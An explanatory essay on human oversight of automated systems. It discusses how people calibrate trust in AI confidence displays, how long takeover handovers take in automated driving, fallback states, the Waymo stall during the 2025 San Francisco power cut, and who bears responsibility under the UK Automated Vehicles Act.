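| What the display did | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard confidence | 62% | 86% |
| Confidence too high | 55% | 87% |
| Confidence too low | 62% | 88% |
| Confidence reversed (low when the AI was correct) | 42% | 69% |

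Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a short equation. If the display shows a confidence of c, the participant believes the answer is correct with probability v, where

log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c / (1 − c)].

Here b is her baseline trust and w is the weight she gives to the display. After each trial, the model adjusts both in proportion to her error. When c is 50 per cent, the last term is zero, so only b matters. Among people with the overconfident display, the average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9. At first they treated a reading of 50 per cent as a 65 per cent chance that the answer was correct, and by the end as a 13 per cent chance.

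Reversed confidence was much harder. In that group, 44 per cent of people were still correct on no more than 60 per cent of the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15 per cent of people in the other groups.

The ferry's monitor would learn more slowly, because she seldom finds out whether the display was right. If the display shows 97 per cent confidence that the water ahead is clear and nothing happens, there may have been no swimmer, or a swimmer may have moved away. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing.

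### Why confidence fails in new conditions

Engineers check a confidence display against outcomes. Of the objects that the ferry's detector labels with 90 per cent confidence, about 90 per cent should have the right label. The check does not cover conditions missing from the test data. Because the network computes its confidence from the same features as its answer, it may mistake a kayak for a wave and still report high confidence.

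An overall check can easily miss the problem. Suppose labels with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time by day but only half the time at dusk, and 2 per cent of them come at dusk. Overall they are right

0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 89.2 per cent

of the time, which looks fine. A monitor who has learned by day to take the display at face value will probably do the same at dusk. Her correction is based on familiar conditions too.

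Designers can display a second score beside the system's prediction score to show how familiar the input is. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, used such a display for an AI system that judges whether a skin lesion is a melanoma. In one case the melanoma score was 98 out of 100, but the reliability score was only 11 because the image was unlike the training data. The second score helps only if it falls when the input is unfamiliar and the user gives it more weight than the more striking prediction score.

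### Explaining a machine's limits

Ventura and colleagues ran that experiment mainly to see whether people judge an AI system better if somebody explains its limits first. They recruited a representative sample of 418 people in the UK and divided them into five groups. The first group saw no example predictions, the second saw confident ones, the third saw unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each and was told that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction. Everyone then rated 15 predictions for trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy. Each prediction came with a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced it most.

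Explaining the AI's limits had a small and inconsistent effect. Ventura and colleagues compared people's ratings with six measures of the AI's performance. The group that learned about the limits differed significantly from the group with no examples in three of the six comparisons for trust and four for estimated accuracy. On average, the introduction accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in how far people's ratings were from the AI's performance, while the set of 15 cases a person saw accounted for more than 30 per cent.

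Ventura and colleagues conclude that people noticed differences in quality between the sets. That may be partly true, but the figure could also arise if they noticed nothing. If everyone rated every set 70, they would be exactly right about a set with 70 per cent accuracy and 20 points too high for one with 50 per cent, so the set would explain all the variation in their errors. The choice of set explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

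People's trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either. Unlike the participants who judged coloured dots, they never learned which predictions were correct. A ferry owner who wants her monitors' trust to become better calibrated with experience should therefore show them the outcomes, including errors that caused no harm.

Explanations of single decisions have a similar weakness. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which explanations increased trust without reliably improving decisions. They also cite evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to commit to their own judgement before seeing the machine's, though this would suit a training exercise better than an emergency.

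### Correcting trust while the system runs

A program could also estimate the user's trust during operation and intervene when that trust seems too high or too low. *CRIDIT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes such a program for a chatbot. It scores how trustworthy the chatbot is and how much the user trusts it, estimating the user's trust mainly from whether she accepts the chatbot's answers. If the two scores differ by more than a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, the program displays a warning and may also instruct the chatbot to correct or explain its answer.

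Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, producing 144 recorded steps. Observers secretly added flaws to some answers. In 16 of 25 such cases, the estimate of the user's trust did not change. The standard warning about too much trust, shown on its own, left the estimate unchanged in 21 of 26 cases.

Correcting the answer reduced the gap between the user's trust score and the chatbot's own score in all six cases of apparent overtrust, while explanations that only added information did so in one of four. But this is little evidence of how corrections affect people's trust, because the chatbot's score rose automatically whenever an observer recorded a correction. The gap could shrink even if the user's trust stayed the same or rose.

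The chatbot also started every session with a trustworthiness score of 0.925, taken from a general test of its language model, so every user counted as trusting it too little before seeing any answers. A similar program on the ferry might tell a wary new monitor to relax because the ferry had done well in the builder's trials. Ding and colleagues identify this starting score as a fault in their design, and they do not claim that their methods improve trust. The study had 15 people and its scores depend on observers' judgement, so it is mainly useful for showing what such a program would need to measure.

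### From the alarm to the lever

None of these signals helps unless the monitor can act on them in time. Suppose the original ferry is travelling at 3 metres a second when its radar detects something 50 metres ahead. The software cannot identify the object, so it sounds an alarm and leaves the decision to the monitor, who is filling in the log. With invented but plausible times, the handover might go like this:

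| Step | What the monitor does | Time since the alarm | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Hears a buzzer | 0 s | 50 m |
| Attention | Looks up from the log | 1 s | 47 m |
| Understanding | Finds a kayak and realises that the ferry is not slowing | 4 s | 38 m |
| Decision | Chooses to stop instead of turning | 5.5 s | 33.5 m |
| Action | Reaches the lever and orders full reverse | 6.5 s | 30.5 m |

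The ferry needs 36 metres to stop, so it hits the kayak at about 1.3 metres a second. She has only 4.7 seconds for the whole sequence. If the software had reversed the propellers when it sounded the alarm, the ferry would have stopped with 14 metres to spare.

The steps can overlap. The monitor might grab the lever within a second, before she has seen the kayak, but she would not yet be in control in any useful sense. An owner who measured only how long she took to touch the lever would think the handover had gone well.

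### How long drivers take

Most of the evidence on handovers comes from automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined take-over time as the time from an alarm or a critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 results averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from a study in which drivers had a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry.

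Comparisons within studies show what makes drivers slower or faster:

| Condition | Average change in take-over time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Having a longer time available | 1.35 s slower |
| Having eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s faster |
| Hearing an alarm instead of only seeing one | 1.41 s faster |

The results for closed eyes and for types of alarm each come from five or fewer studies. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age.

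In the statistical model, these conditions multiply the takeover time. The baseline is 2.15 seconds for a driver who hears an urgent alarm while looking at a fixed screen. Holding a device multiplies this by 1.26, and having to allow for other traffic multiplies it by 1.20, so a driver facing both would take about 3.2 seconds on average.

People took over faster on their second attempt, and most of the studies tested each person more than once. The measured times may therefore be too short for systems that rarely fail, because a monitor who gets one urgent handover a year will respond more like someone on a first attempt every time.

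Safety also depends more on the slowest people than on the average. In one study of older drivers who were reading when the alarm sounded, the mean response time was 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If the times followed a lognormal distribution, which is common and has a long tail of slow responses, about 8 per cent of these drivers would need more than seven seconds and 1 per cent more than ten. The situation was not urgent, so some of them may have responded more slowly than they could have. But studies often left out people who never responded, which makes the published averages too low. Zhang and colleagues say their results cannot show how much time is safe.

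*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles. Nearly all of the studies used simulators. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, the average response time was only 1.14 seconds. Drivers who test automated cars for a living may respond faster than other drivers because they expect trouble.

### Touching the controls and regaining control

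Liang and colleagues point out that researchers define the start of manual driving differently. Some measure until the driver's hands return to the wheel, and others until the first deliberate input, usually when the steering wheel has turned by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by more than 10 per cent. The time drivers take to return their hands to the wheel hardly varies between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. The time to the first deliberate input varies more because it includes understanding what is happening.

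Even the first deliberate input does not show that the driver has regained full control, because she still has to complete the manoeuvre and steady the car. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

Liang and colleagues therefore divide the time a car should allow into two parts:

time budget = predicted take-over time + buffer.

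Ten studies recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds for drivers to take back control. Drivers in those studies took an average of 2.65 seconds to make their first input, which left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds within the recommended budgets. They therefore needed more than twice as long after their first input as before it. Researchers often use a budget of seven seconds, although some of them found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation after that long.

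Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it, so a longer time budget is not always better. Liang and colleagues suggest that cars should adjust the budget to the driver and the traffic. Cameras and sensors could show whether the driver is looking at the road and has their hands free, but if the car underestimated how much time drivers need, those who need the most would be in the greatest danger.

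A time budget for the handover cannot help if the car does not detect that a handover is needed. The software in the Tempe crash, for example, raised no alarm until 0.2 seconds before impact.

### Stopping without the monitor

A machine can also bring itself to a state where little harm is likely while it waits for help. Engineers call this a minimal risk condition in cars, and the equivalent in the IMO's code for ships is the fallback state. A car may stop in its lane or pull over, and the ferry may hold its position outside the shipping channel.

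Slowing down can also give the monitor much more time. Suppose the ferry starts braking when the alarm sounds at 50 metres and slows to 1.5 metres a second. It reaches that speed after 12 seconds, with 21.5 metres left, and needs only 10.5 metres to stop. The monitor has another 7.3 seconds before the ferry must brake again, or about 19 in all instead of 4.7. If she does nothing in that time, the software can stop the ferry.

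Whether stopping is the safest choice depends on how long the machine must wait for help. Suppose a ferry that has stopped in the channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance each minute of being hit by another ship. If help takes 20 minutes, the total risk is about 1 in 500. Continuing to the pier with a detector that may be unreliable takes three minutes at a risk of 1 in 2,000 a minute, or about 1 in 670 in total, which is slightly safer. If help takes only five minutes, the risk from stopping is 1 in 2,000, so stopping is clearly safer.

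The owner needs to know how quickly somebody will respond before choosing the fallback state. Response time is hardest to predict when the same event stops many machines at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at its height, and videos showed Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

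The cars' designers had anticipated dark traffic lights. According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. On that Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark signals, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of the delayed cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in groups.

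Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and 20 remote workers, and each request takes a worker 30 seconds. The workers can answer 40 requests a minute. Normally each car asks for help once every 50 minutes, which makes about 20 requests a minute, and cars rarely have to wait. In a power cut, each car asks four times as often, after every 12.5 minutes of driving. At first 80 requests arrive each minute, and the queue grows. Stopped cars send no new requests, so the system settles when 500 cars are driving and the other 500 are blocking the road. Each car then drives for 12.5 minutes and stands still for 12.5.

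Extra staff would help, but the company would need twice as many for an event that might happen once a year. Waymo chose instead to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". If the cars in the example requested a check only once in 30 minutes, the 20 workers could keep up, but nobody would check some of the decisions that used to be checked. How much this reduces safety depends on how often the workers were catching real errors, which Waymo did not report. It also did not report how many cars stalled or how long they waited, so we can learn little from the 7,000 successful crossings about how often the system failed.

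Stanford CIS, which studies technology and law, noted that some of the taxis were blocking one another. Workers might then have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately. Workers who answer a long queue of requests in the order they arrive could reach a car that is blocking ten others last.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving car expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate, though, because the software determines how often the cars ask for help. A company that sets a cautious threshold for asking also needs enough people to answer.

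The power cut also affected mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo blamed the backlog and did not mention the networks, but a shorter queue would not help a car that cannot reach anyone. Axios warned that hundreds of stranded robotaxis could be an obstruction in an earthquake, flood or fire. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after such a poor response to a blackout, regulators should require some proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. Showing that the cars can handle dark traffic lights would be only a small part of that proof, since an earthquake may also break roads and cut the cars off from their remote workers.

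### Who is responsible when there was no time

If the ferry hits the kayak 20 seconds after the alarm, an investigator may reasonably ask why the monitor did nothing. Blaming her would be much less fair if she had only 4.7 seconds. Yet she is the person on the bridge, and the investigator will see from the log that she had the power to take over.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame when it fails, protecting the technology and its makers. Her examples include the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after the speed sensors iced up, and the pilots suddenly had to take over in confusing conditions. They had little recent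 practice at flying by hand at that altitude. People and machines had shared control of the plane, but much of the public blame fell on the pilots.

The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits this argument. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But an attentive driver would probably have had time to prevent the crash, and Elish's objection is strongest when even an attentive person could not have intervened. Even when the operator could have intervened, it is still unfair to ignore the company that designed a job people do badly.

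The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates driver assistance, which a person must watch constantly, from self-driving features that the government has authorised. While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. A company called the "authorised self-driving entity" answers to the regulator for the car's driving. The user-in-charge keeps other duties, such as having insurance and being fit to drive.

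The car can ask her to take over by issuing a "transition demand". Under the Act, the demand must give her enough time to prepare and take control, and the car must keep driving safely in the meantime. It must also be able to deal safely with the situation if she doesn't respond. Her immunity ends when the transition period does, even if she has not taken over.

This answers much of Elish's objection, since nobody may blame the user for a crash that happens before she has had time to act. It is still hard to decide how much time is enough. A period that suits the average driver would be too short for some slower drivers, who would become legally responsible for a car they did not yet control. Requiring the car to cope without them reduces the danger but may not settle who is to blame if it copes badly.

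The Act also does not give this immunity to the operator of a test car like the one in Tempe, because her job is to watch the road. For taxis with nobody in charge on board, it provides for licensed operators, so a company could not make its passengers responsible for a queue of stranded cars. The Act does not apply to ships, but the ferry's owner could adopt the same principle in her own rules by stating how many seconds' warning the monitor must get and accepting responsibility for anything that happens before that time is up.
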